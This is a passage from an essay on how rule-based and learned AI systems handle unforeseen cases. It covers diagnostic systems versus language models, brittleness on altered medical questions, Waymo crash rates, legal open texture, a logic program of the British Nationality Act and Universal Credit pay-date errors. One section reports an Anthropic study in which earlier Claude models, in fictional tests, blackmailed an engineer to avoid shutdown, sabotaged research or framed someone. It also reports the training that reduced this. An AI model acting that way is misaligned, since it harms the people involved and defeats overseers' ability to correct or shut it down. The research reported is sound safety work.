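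Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate this with a story about an army that trained a network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The network did well, even on pictures the researchers had kept out of the training, but it failed completely on a new batch. Somebody eventually noticed that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers call the story a legend, so it is not evidence. But it does show how a test can miss such a mistake, because the pictures kept out of the training had the same difference in weather as the rest.

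They added that designers still choose the features, the training cases and the desired outputs. Two networks can agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones, for instance because their connections started with different strengths. The brothers thought a network might require a body, needs and upbringing like a person's to share our sense of what is reasonable. They made an exception for isolated fields such as chess, where they saw no theoretical obstacle.

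The Dreyfus brothers were right about chess, which neural networks now play better than any person. Language models are evidence against their broader claim that only a human life could provide a sense of relevance. These models have no body or childhood, yet they usually respond to ordinary requests in ways people find reasonable, probably because they learn from human writing, which contains much of that sense. However, a model can agree with people about ordinary cases and still differ from them about unusual ones.

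### From a form to free text

A physician using MYCIN had to fit each patient into 65 parameters, whereas a language model can take the physician's notes as they are. The ferry company's log had no entry for worms, but a ferryman who can write freely may report small holes in the planks even if nobody foresaw the need. Ordinary language also lets people combine old words into new descriptions and define new words. Claim 2, that no fixed vocabulary can express every difference that matters, is therefore a much weaker objection to systems that accept free text.

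Free text also helps when the meaning of a question depends on context. If a nurse's notes mention an operation that morning, a language model can use that information to interpret "Is the patient eating?" The model may still misread the situation, but its builders don't have to list possible situations in advance or write rules about which context applies.

McCarthy's cholera patient is therefore no longer much of a test. Medical texts explain that cholera patients need fluids, so the answer appears many times in the training data of a model trained on such texts. A modern equivalent would have to involve a danger that no text connects with the disease. Otherwise the model might produce the correct answer from memory, even if it could not have worked it out from facts about dehydration.

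The proof about fixed vocabularies still applies to whatever text a language model receives. If the notes on two patients are identical, the model has no basis for treating them differently, even if the patients differ in ways the notes omit. The model can ask a question, as the emergency doctors could, but this helps only if it is the right question and somebody can answer it.

People also decide what a system learns from and what counts as success. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that models that predict things like protein structure generally receive a problem people have defined, a fixed representation of inputs and outputs, data people have selected, and an outside measure of success. Language models represent cases much less restrictively, but their developers still select training data and set goals. King regards it as an unresolved challenge for a machine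 to change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, argued that systems trained on large amounts of data are also brittle. They pointed to image-recognition programs that misidentified objects and self-driving cars that made mistakes no sensible driver would make. These examples predate today's models, so they are weak evidence about what those models can do. Their distinction between having common-sense knowledge and using it is still useful. A program may answer, when asked, that dehydration kills, but fail to apply this fact when it recommends a treatment. To test whether a program applies what it has learned, researchers need cases it cannot have memorised.

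### An expert system against two language models

Massachusetts General Hospital has been developing DXplain, an expert system for diagnosis, since the 1980s. Its knowledge base describes more than 2,680 diseases using more than 6,100 clinical findings. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

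The researchers gave the language models the text of each case and asked for at least 25 possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain cannot read such text, so people had to encode it. Three physicians marked the findings in each case, and if at least two of them marked a finding, two of the researchers translated it into DXplain's vocabulary. Nobody doing this work knew the correct diagnosis. The researchers then checked whether the correct diagnosis was among each system's first 25 suggestions.

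| Cases in which the system listed the correct diagnosis (out of 36) | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among 25 suggestions, without laboratory results | 20 | 15 | 14 |
| Among 25 suggestions, with laboratory results | 26 | 23 | 21 |
| Among the first 5, with laboratory results | 14 | 13 | 8 |

DXplain did best, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The comparison also favoured DXplain in some ways. The laboratory that developed it ran the study, its knowledge base happened to include all 36 correct diagnoses, and physicians had read the cases for it. The two language models dated from March 2024 and were not designed for medicine. They still came close to a system built on four decades of specialised work, which suggests that training on general text can replace much of the labour of writing medical knowledge by hand.

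The physicians' markings also bear on Winograd's argument, because they show that it is hard to decide in advance what matters, even for physicians reading the same page. All three marked 91 percent of the findings a case contained, but they agreed much less about which findings mattered. Of the findings that at least one physician thought relevant to the diagnosis, all three chose only 20 percent, and about half were chosen by only one physician. When the researchers gave DXplain only the findings that at least two physicians thought relevant, along with the relevant laboratory results, it listed the correct diagnosis in 23 cases instead of 26.

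Some of DXplain's failures were ordinary gaps and errors. Its description of cryoglobulinemia, a disorder of proteins in the blood, left out one abnormal protein that a patient had. In another patient, it counted three weeks of chest pain too strongly against the correct diagnosis, a tear in the aorta. Its builders can fix both problems. Other cases were hard for a different reason. In one, a rare disease caused only fever, chills and other common signs.

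The systems often failed on different patients. Across all versions of the test, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis at least once for 27 of the 36 patients, and one or both language models did so for 6 of the other 9. A physician who consulted all three systems could therefore have found the correct diagnosis in their lists for 33 patients, though she would have had to pick it out from dozens of wrong ones.

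The way researchers ask the question also seems to affect the result. Feldman and colleagues mention an earlier test by Rutledge, in which GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis among its top six for 61 percent of the same cases. In their own test, GPT-4 was given laboratory results and listed the correct diagnosis among its top five for only 36 percent. One extra place on the list is unlikely to explain the gap.

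Newer models do considerably better on published cases. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* reports results on 1,426 case quizzes from the medical website Medscape. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 60.6 percent correctly, GPT-4 Turbo 82.1 percent, GPT-4o 88.4 percent and o1 94.3 percent. The answer that most Medscape readers chose was correct 85 percent of the time. Some of the quizzes may have been in the models' training data, and picking from four or five answers is easier than making a diagnosis without a list. Even so, the models have improved so quickly that a result from early 2024 is a poor guide to what language models can do now.

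### Removing the familiar answer

Researchers can also check for memorised answers by altering a published question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical test and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The change removes the familiar answer but leaves the medicine the same, so a model should still do well if it works out what the patient needs rather than looking for an answer it has seen before.

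All six models did worse on the altered questions. The results for three of them show the range:

| Model | Correct on the original questions (out of 68) | Correct on the altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, reasoning models trained to work through a problem before answering, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues concluded that language models are more brittle than their test scores suggest and that hospitals should use them only in supporting roles, with human oversight.

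The alteration may also have made the questions harder for a reason unrelated to memorised answers. Choosing "none of the other answers" requires being confident that every other answer is wrong, while choosing the best of several treatments only requires comparing them. Physicians might do worse on such questions too, but the researchers did not test any. The drop therefore shows that the models depended on the form of the question, but not how much more they depended on it than people would.

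*Context Matching is not Reasoning* describes a similar problem in eight models from the same period. The models gave inconsistent answers when researchers changed features that are taken for granted in multiple-choice questions, and the smaller models were affected most. In some conditions, extra reasoning made the results worse. Stronger models have since replaced nearly all the models in these two studies, so the sizes of the drops are out of date.

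A learned system may cover far more than an expert system, but the results suggest that its limits are harder to find, and this difference may last longer. MYCIN's builders could say roughly where its competence ended because they had written its vocabulary and rules. The altered questions concerned the same diseases and treatments as the originals, so a list of the subjects a model covers would not have predicted its mistakes.

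### Practising the test or learning the reasons

If developers cannot list the cases a learned system will meet, they need its training to carry over to cases unlike the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examines how to achieve this. In tests with fictional dilemmas, earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations with users, but in the tests the model could use software tools to act on its own.

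The researchers thought that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on patterns from its original training text, including stories about AI systems that turn against people. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The researchers acknowledged that nobody can list every scenario in which a model might misbehave and train on all of them. This is the gap of anticipation that Winograd described, except that the missing pieces are training examples instead of rules.

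Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 percent |
| Examples of good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15 percent |
| Similar examples whose responses discuss ethics and values | About 30 million | About 3 percent |
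| More examples of that kind | About 85 million | About 1 percent |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1 percent |

In the first set of examples, the model always behaved correctly in situations very like the tests, but training on them hardly helped. The advice was much less like the tests, because the user had the dilemma and the model only discussed it, yet it worked as well as a set of texts about test-like situations that was 28 times as large. The quality of the advice was essential. Without a final step in which a model rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate was 19 percent.

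MYCIN's tetracycline rule had a similar weakness, because the program stored the prohibition without the reason for it. The first set of examples tended to show the right action without the reason. The results suggest that training can also convey some of the reason, and that this helps in situations unlike those in the examples. Lenat had hoped that general knowledge would give Cyc this sort of flexibility.

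The researchers also ran a broader assessment of behaviour, in situations that did not resemble the training. The model trained on advice scored best overall, ahead of the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas before release, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Developers who looked only at the blackmail test would have been misled, like the army in the story about the tanks.

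Anthropic tested its own models here, and people or programs at the company devised the unfamiliar situations, so the results cannot establish how the models behave in situations nobody has thought of. OpenAI found a similar effect when it trained models to show beneficial traits in realistic conversations. It reports that seemingly unrelated behaviour also improved and held up better when people tried to steer the models towards harm.

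### Driverless cars and road closures

Waymo's driverless cars, which rely heavily on trained networks, have driven far enough for researchers to compare them with human drivers. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Combined with the 82% reduction, this implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but cautions that they depend on the method of comparison.

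An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the advantage varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. An average from one place therefore does not reliably predict results in another, as was also true of the invented chemical spills.

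On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its cars off the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes two incidents from that month. Three cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 with workers and equipment present, and another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles attempting to block Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the first incident to November 5. Waymo said neither incident led to a collision or an injury.

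The crash figures and the order are compatible, because a average crash rate can be low even when a system has a serious weakness in rare situations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one mile in 10,000 passes through a road closure, and that a driverless car is 20 times as likely as a human driver to crash there but 82 percent less likely to crash everywhere else. Its overall crash rate would still be about 82 percent lower than a human driver's. That average is the more useful figure for a passenger choosing how to cross the city, but it doesn't reflect the much higher risk to someone working at a road closure.

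Any one car rarely meets a road closure, but closures are foreseeable. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars responded to construction zones. According to ABC News, the department noted that the later incursion happened despite restrictions and corrections made after similar incidents. So Waymo knew about this kind of problem and had tried to fix it, but had not succeeded.

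A likely reason is that closures vary so much. Workers may mark one with cones, signs, parked trucks or a line of patrol cars, and a human driver recognises all of these by working out what the people there are trying to do. The word "closure" groups them by purpose, much as "eating" groups different acts in a hospital. More examples may teach a network to recognise most closures, but the effect of each correction is less certain than that of a new rule in R1, where an engineer could see which orders the rule would affect. California now requires Waymo to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeways. Overall crash figures cannot provide that evidence, so Waymo will have to test the cars on many different closures.

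### Can language models write the rules?

Many organisations will want to keep explicit rules, because people can inspect them and see why a system reached its conclusion. The old objection was the cost of writing and updating them, which was high for both XCON and Project Halo. A language model can draft rules from a guideline in minutes, which removes much of the cost of writing them. The cost of finding and correcting mistakes depends on how often the drafts are wrong.

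Even if a model redrafted the 3,100 XCON rules that changed in a year and got only one in 50 wrong, someone would have to find 62 faulty rules. Some would be easy to catch. A program like the one that checked ONCOCIN can find combinations of conditions that no rule covers, and a ripple-down rules system can compare a new rule with stored cases. A rule that is complete and consistent but misstates the guideline is harder to detect. The chemistry teams in Project Halo made mistakes of this kind when they overlooked assumptions that chemists take for granted, and a model that drafts rules from the same pages could overlook them too.

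A language model could also help maintain rules that people have written. Feldman and colleagues suggest asking one to justify a correct diagnosis that DXplain missed, so that the builders can find the error in the knowledge base. For the patient with cryoglobulinemia, the answer might include the missing protein. This would speed up the kind of correction R1's builders got by questioning experts, although somebody would still have to know that DXplain had missed the diagnosis.

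The same researchers have used a language model for the encoding step. The model picks out the clinical findings in a physician's notes and translates them into DXplain's vocabulary. The researchers call this work preliminary and think the model can do it reliably, but they give no error rate. If it works, it will save physicians the encoding work that DXplain needed in the comparison.

However, this arrangement brings back the fixed vocabulary. A physician's notes might mention that a patient has just returned from a cave expedition. If DXplain has no term for caves, the language model has to leave the expedition out, and the rules then run without it. The language model could have used that fact if it had made the diagnosis itself. Builders can reduce the loss by having the model report anything in the notes that fits no term, so that a physician can decide whether it matters. But DXplain's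 physicians often disagreed about which details mattered. A model that reports every unmatched detail may also produce too many warnings to read, while one that reports only the important details has to judge relevance before the rules run.

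## Can law be encoded for cases its drafters did not foresee?

Law seems well suited to knowledge-based systems in one respect. Legislators have already written the rules down, so a builder does not have to draw them out of an expert one mistake at a time, as R1's builders did. But a wrong answer may be harder to identify in law than in medicine. If DXplain does not account for a patient's cave expedition and gives the wrong diagnosis, later tests can show what disease the patient had. When a new kind of case falls at the edge of a legal category, there may be no comparable way to test the system's answer.

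### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. A word has open texture if there could be something for which neither people's use of the word nor any other fact settles whether the word applies (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019, *Open Texture and Analyticity*). In Waismann's example, you check that there is a cat next door by seeing it, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. People's past use of the word "cat" does not determine whether this is an extraordinary cat or a new species, because they have always assumed that cats do not do such things.

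Vagueness is a different problem from open texture. "Tall" is vague because its ordinary use leaves many everyday cases in doubt, but people could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Legislators often draw such lines, as when the *British Nationality Act 1981* defines a minor as anyone under eighteen. "Mother", by contrast, was clear in nearly every case until one woman could supply an egg and another give birth to the child. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, since nobody can write a rule for a doubt that has not occurred to them. Ben-Yami (2025) objects in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* that definitions are not the only way to draw a boundary. Courts, for instance, also draw boundaries by deciding cases.

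### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. His best-known example, from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it may or may not forbid bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He wrote that in the penumbra "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

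Hart also described a judge who avoids that responsibility by picking three features of a standard vehicle: it normally travels on land, can carry a person and propels itself. The judge then has to ban a child's electric car and admit bicycles. A program with those three terms would derive the same result, but logic cannot show that they were the right features to choose.

The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1931. A man had taken a stolen aeroplane across state lines, and a statute made it a crime to do this with any stolen "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but the Court held that the statute did not cover aircraft.

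In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why legislators cannot settle everything in advance. They do not know every combination of circumstances that will arise, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have never imagined. For example, a council that bans cars has chosen quiet over drivers' convenience but has not weighed quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars. The second reason concerns the council's aims more than its words, so Bix (1991) distinguishes Hart's open texture, which rests largely on policy, from Waismann's.

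Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with a case in which the meaning of the word is clear. Some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial (discussed in Schauer, 2008). A truck is a vehicle, so a program would forbid the memorial without flagging the case as doubtful, even though it is uncertain whether the rule should apply.

None of these cases is a drafting error. If the council votes to ban vehicles heavier than 20 kilograms and a clerk types 200, someone can correct the text by checking the record of the vote. But if the council's members never considered toy cars, no record would show whether they meant to ban them.

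### Is Peter a British citizen?

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act into logic without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe the result in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and there was not yet a body of court decisions about it. The translation covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in about 500 rules, and a small demonstration system ran about 150 of them.

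Under section 1(1), a child born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or is settled there. In simplified form, the program's rule is:

Person X acquires citizenship under section 1(1) on date D if:

- X's birthplace is in the United Kingdom;
- X's date of birth is D;
- D is no earlier than 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect; and
- a parent of X is a citizen or settled in the United Kingdom on D.

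The engine works backward from the question, as MYCIN's did. In the group's example, a user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984:

1. Peter must be alive on that date, must have acquired citizenship by then and must not have lost it. The user reports that he was born on 3 May 1983 and has not died.
2. The engine tries section 1(1). It asks whether Peter was born in the United Kingdom, and the user answers yes. It works out for itself that his birth came after the Act took effect.
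3. It now needs a qualifying parent and asks who Peter's father is. The user can type "why" to see the rules that led to this question, then answers "William".
4. William was born in 1952, so section 1(1) cannot make him a citizen. The engine rules out other routes, such as adoption, and reaches section 11, which covers people who already had a certain status when the Act took effect. It asks whether William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies at the end of 1982 and had the right to live in the country under the Immigration Act 1971. The user answers yes to both.
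5. Peter has neither renounced his citizenship nor been deprived of it, so the engine concludes that he is a citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", it displays the proof.

Most of these questions are about dates, places and family relationships. But William's right to live in the country depends on a different statute, the 1971 Act, and a user who does not know the answer may need a lawyer. The program is therefore reliable only if somebody else applies that Act correctly.

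### Good character, discretion and "unless"

Some conditions in the Act are vague, such as "good character" and sufficient knowledge of English. The group's simplest treatment was to assume that such a condition holds and state the assumption in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". The user can then see what remains to be judged. Rules of thumb from earlier decisions could have narrowed the question further, but the group deliberately left them out.

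The Act also gives the Secretary of State discretion, in special circumstances, to extend a period in one provision from twelve months to six years. The builders wrote one rule for the normal period and another for the longer one, which applies only if the minister has decided to allow it. The program can then work out what follows from the minister's decision, but it does not make that decision.

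"Unless" clauses were harder. The group handled most exceptions with a default rule that treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. This works where the Act lists every exception, but it goes wrong for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent, unless somebody shows the contrary. Suppose nobody knows who the parents are:

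1. The program cannot prove that either parent qualifies.
2. By the default rule, it concludes that neither does.
3. It takes this as showing the contrary and refuses to conclude that the baby is a citizen.

Parliament intended the opposite. The program had treated a lack of evidence that the parents qualified as evidence that they did not. To avoid this, the group made the program ask the user whether the parents lacked the necessary status, but only after both parents had been identified.

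Other corrections required changes throughout the program. Sadri first encoded "x is a parent of y" as a permanent fact. But under the Act at that time, a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate if the parents later married. So the group had to add a date to the relation and change every rule that used it. They wrote that whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck", depending on the terms they had chosen at the start.

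They also found a case that the drafters seemed to have missed. An abandoned baby becomes a citizen because the parents are unknown, but the parents are later identified and neither met the Act's requirements. The earlier conclusion would have to be withdrawn, but the Act had no provision for this. This is a missing rule, like the gaps in ONCOCIN, but a programmer who decided whether the child remained a citizen would be making law.

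### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who wrote his doctoral thesis on legal expert systems in the early 1980s, attacked the Imperial College approach in 1986. He thought the group had mistaken the text of a statute for the law. In his view, a legal rule has no settled meaning that a programmer can encode before lawyers and judges interpret it. He returned to the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010), where he also criticises Hart for supposing that most law has an agreed core.

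Leith's evidence comes from interviews he and John Morison conducted with barristers. A barrister who worked on alcohol licensing said that court decisions had defined every word of the statute. Another said that success in almost every case depended on the judge. Leith asks readers to picture two opponents in court, each waving a printout from an expert system that lists them as the winner.

These interviews are good evidence about disputes that reach barristers but weaker evidence about law in general, because people rarely pay a barrister to argue about a point that nobody doubts. An official may handle thousands of births like Peter's without any disagreement over what "born in the United Kingdom" means. Hart answered sceptics that general words would be useless for communication without such plain cases. Sergot and colleagues also claimed less than Leith's picture of rival printouts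 implies. They set out to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, and called simulating legal reasoning a much more difficult problem. The program could leave a person to judge "good character" and still apply the remaining rules.

Leith's objection remains strong where the builders do not know which terms to leave to a person. They could tell that "good character" was uncertain by reading it, but "mother" looks as definite as "born on 3 May 1983" and becomes uncertain only when a birth is unusual. A builder who sends only the obviously vague terms to an official will miss "mother".

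Leith also argued that legal expert systems failed because they did not meet lawyers' needs. The barristers valued knowing procedure and how to present the facts more than knowing the rules. That may explain why lawyers did not use the programs, but it does not show that the programs gave wrong answers. MYCIN also went unused on the wards, despite its good advice.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

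Anne Gardner tried to make a program find the doubtful terms itself. In *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987), she worked on offer and acceptance, the part of contract law that determines whether two people have made a contract. Richard Susskind noted in a review that she wanted her model to make sense to legal philosophers as well as AI researchers.

Suppose a buyer sends a telegram asking whether a merchant will supply a carload of salt at a stated price. The program has to decide whether this is an offer. In outline, Gardner's method works like this:

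1. The program looks for legal rules that define the term. If rules compete and give different answers, the question is hard.
2. If the legal rules run out before they reach the facts, the program tries rules about the ordinary meaning of the words, which may give a tentative answer.
3. It compares the facts with examples taken from earlier cases. If some of them support the opposite answer, the question is hard. If none does, the tentative answer stands and the question is easy.
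4. If ordinary meaning gives no answer and the examples do not settle the matter either, the question is hard.

When a question is hard, the program works out what would follow from each answer instead of choosing one, so that a lawyer can see whether the choice affects the result. For example, if there would be no contract either way, nobody needs to decide whether the telegram was an offer.

This method improves on a fixed list of vague terms, because the same term can be easy to apply in one case and hard in the next. But it depends on its examples: Fuller's truck is a vehicle by ordinary meaning, so the program will classify the question as easy unless it already has a case in which a court allowed something similar. Like the systems that warn about unfamiliar cases, it needs some recorded sign that this truck is different. A builder could add "is on a pedestal" to the vocabulary, but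 would first have to think of monuments.

### Writing law as code

The Imperial College group expected its methods to be useful for payroll, pensions and other administrative rules as well as for citizenship. Catala, a programming language designed at the French institute Inria for tax and benefit rules, takes a similar approach. A programmer and a lawyer go through a statute together and write the code for each article next to its text. An exception in one article can override a general rule in another, much as in default logic. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict and gives no answer. When the designers encoded French family benefits, they found an error in the official calculator.

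Catala's designers intended the language for areas where the law leaves little room for interpretation and in effect describes a calculation. Even there, some judgments stay outside the code. Family benefits depend partly on who has "effective and permanent" care of a child. The Catala program takes the answer as an input and calculates the payment from it, so an official still has to establish who has that care. Denis Merigoux, one of the designers, has criticised more ambitious projects in AI and law. He links their goals to legal formalism, the tendency to treat legal decisions as deductions from rules, and sees a tension between those goals and the rule of law.

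Robert Kowalski, a member of the Imperial College group, has worked on making such programs easier to read. *Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) presents a language in which rules, including those that state permissions and obligations, look like English sentences but run as a logic program. A lawyer who can read the rules is more likely to notice that a programmer has misunderstood the statute, but readable rules don't help with a case that neither of them has considered.

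Encoding a law may be most useful before it takes effect. Sergot and colleagues proposed running draft rules on test cases, and Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act made a similar observation when they saw the program in January 1984. If the drafters had tested the rules on the abandoned baby whose parents turn up later, they could have added a provision for it. Legislators, unlike physicians, can change the rules of their subject to close a gap.

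### Who may supply the answer

Waismann used gold as another example of open texture. He imagined a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers reply that scientists could discover whether it is gold, because the word refers to a substance with a nature of its own. Shapiro and Roberts leave open whether this reply is right. Even if it is, it does not help with "vehicle", because studying toy cars cannot show how much noise a council should tolerate for the sake of children.

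Legislation can settle such a question, as it has for the meaning of "mother". When one woman supplies the egg and another gives birth, doctors can establish who did which, but those facts do not determine which of them the law should treat as the mother. Parliament decided this for fertility treatment in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, under which the woman who carries the child is the mother "and no other woman". The *Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002* introduced a separate definition for nationality law, in force since 2006, which also treats the woman who gives birth as the mother. According to the Act's official notes, the purpose of the change was to remove the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate children.

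Legislators can also give a word a meaning that contradicts general knowledge. Since 2009, a child's "father" in British nationality law can be a woman, if she is the child's second legal parent under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. A program with a store of common sense like Cyc's might hold that fathers are male and reject the legally correct answer. To prevent this, its builders would have to put the nationality definition in a separate context.

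The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which follows from the principles that best justify the law as a whole, so judges do not simply choose. If so, a sufficiently knowledgeable program might find that answer. Frederick Schauer also challenges Hart, arguing in *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) that legal rules need not always remain open to new exceptions. On that view, a legal system could keep Fuller's truck out of the park and accept the bad result for the sake of predictability. Whether a program should do the same then depends on the legal system it serves.

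Neither argument shows that a program has the authority to decide such cases. A language model trained on court judgments might predict quite accurately how a judge would rule on a toy car, which could help a parent decide whether to risk a fine. But if the judge rules the other way, the ruling is the law unless a higher court or the legislature changes it. For the same reason, nobody can measure a program's error rate on such cases until someone with authority has settled what counts as an error.

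The nationality legislation still leaves questions of this kind open. A child born abroad on a ship or aircraft registered in the United Kingdom counts as born there if a parent is a British citizen or the child would otherwise be stateless. The drafters defined "ship" to include a hovercraft, but the definitions do not mention spacecraft. If a child is ever born on a spacecraft, a program could check the craft's registration and the parents' citizenship in seconds, but an official, a court or Parliament would still have to decide whether a spacecraft is an aircraft.

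## What happens when automated decisions meet people their categories do not fit?

If a child is born on a spacecraft, an official can refer the question of the child's citizenship to a court. Few cases get that much attention. Many public offices now use programs to make decisions that affect people's lives, without anyone judging the individual case. If a program's categories do not fit someone, that person may lose money or care before any official notices.

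### "The result belongs to no one"

In the essay that Informatica reprinted, Winograd compared expert systems with bureaucracies, whose advantages he took seriously. He cited the sociologist Max Weber, who credited bureaucracy with precision, speed, knowledge of the files, and keeping love and hatred out of official business. Someone facing a hostile clerk has good reason to prefer a fixed rule. Expert systems offer the same predictability, because they too replace judgment with explicit rules.

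Following rules strictly makes decisions rigid. Winograd quoted the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who argued that it makes staff more predictable but causes more trouble with clients. He found it ironic that Simon, also a founder of artificial intelligence, expected rule-following programs to be adaptable. Winograd also argued that organisations work well only because their staff know things that the official procedures leave out. An office that replaces its staff with a program based on those procedures may lose this knowledge without noticing.

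Winograd's most serious worry was about responsibility: "The result belongs to no one," he wrote. A clerk may say "I just follow the rules", and the user of an expert system can say the same of its knowledge base. The person who wrote a rule cannot take responsibility for its effects in a situation she did not foresee, and whoever applies it did not write it and may not know how the program reached its answer.

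A court can still hold an agency liable for such a result, but Winograd said he meant something broader than legal accountability. An agency may be liable for a decision that nobody inside it understands or has the power to correct. Cases from Britain, the United States and Australia show how this happens. They also show how much depends on whether the system lacked a rule, a term or a person's judgment.

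### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, including many who work. The program calculates a working parent's award in three steps:

1. The date of the claim fixes a monthly assessment period. Someone who claims on the 10th has periods that run from the 10th of one month to the 9th of the next.
2. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which passes the figures to the Department for Work and Pensions. The program adds up the wages for the period.
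3. It ignores a fixed amount called the work allowance and deducts a share of the remaining wages from the maximum award. The share was 63 percent at the time of the case described here, and the government cut it to 55 percent in late 2021.

Danielle Johnson, who served meals at a school, made her claim on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods started on the last day of each month. Her employer paid her on the last working day of the month. In 2018 her February wages arrived on 28 February. Her March wages arrived on Thursday 29 March, because 30 March was Good Friday and 31 March was a Saturday. Both payments fell in the same assessment period, so the program counted two months' wages in that period and none in the next.

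Johnson and three other working mothers challenged the system, and the Court of Appeal, in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), decided in their favour. The judgment gives Johnson's monthly pay as £472, her maximum award as about £950 and the 2018 work allowance as £192. These figures produce the following awards:

| Wages counted in the period | Wages above the allowance | Deduction (63 percent) | Award |
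|---|---|---|---|
| One month's (£472) | £280 | £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two months' (£944) | £752 | £473.76 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Her actual awards followed this pattern closely, at about £750, £480 and over £900. Two ordinary periods would bring her £1,547.20 in benefit, but a double period followed by an empty one brings £1,426.24, which is £120.96 less. That loss is 63 percent of the allowance she could not use in the empty period. In 2018, a person with her dates had four empty periods and so lost about £484. Johnson's own estimate was £500. By 2020 the allowance had risen to £292, so each empty period cost £183.96.

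The swings also did harm. Claire Woods, another of the four, once received only £64 after a double period and had to use food banks. She had trained for a career in occupational therapy and wanted to pursue it, but she needed experience in the National Health Service, which pays its staff on the last working day of the month. The benefit was meant to encourage work, but it gave her a reason to avoid that career, and she took a secretarial job at a livestock auction house that agreed to pay her in the first week.

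The department's lawyer accepted that these results were arbitrary, but argued that a system for millions of people needs simple inputs and that an exception for these women would lead to demands from others with uneven incomes, such as people who earn commission. The computer system had already cost £1.3 billion. In evidence, one official estimated that a new calculator would cost at least many hundreds of millions more, while another put the lowest cost of a change at £7.35 million. Staff could correct a case by hand, but each correction would take an hour and a half and carry a higher risk of error. The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants, so correcting each case once would have taken about 127,500 hours, or a year's work for roughly 80 people.

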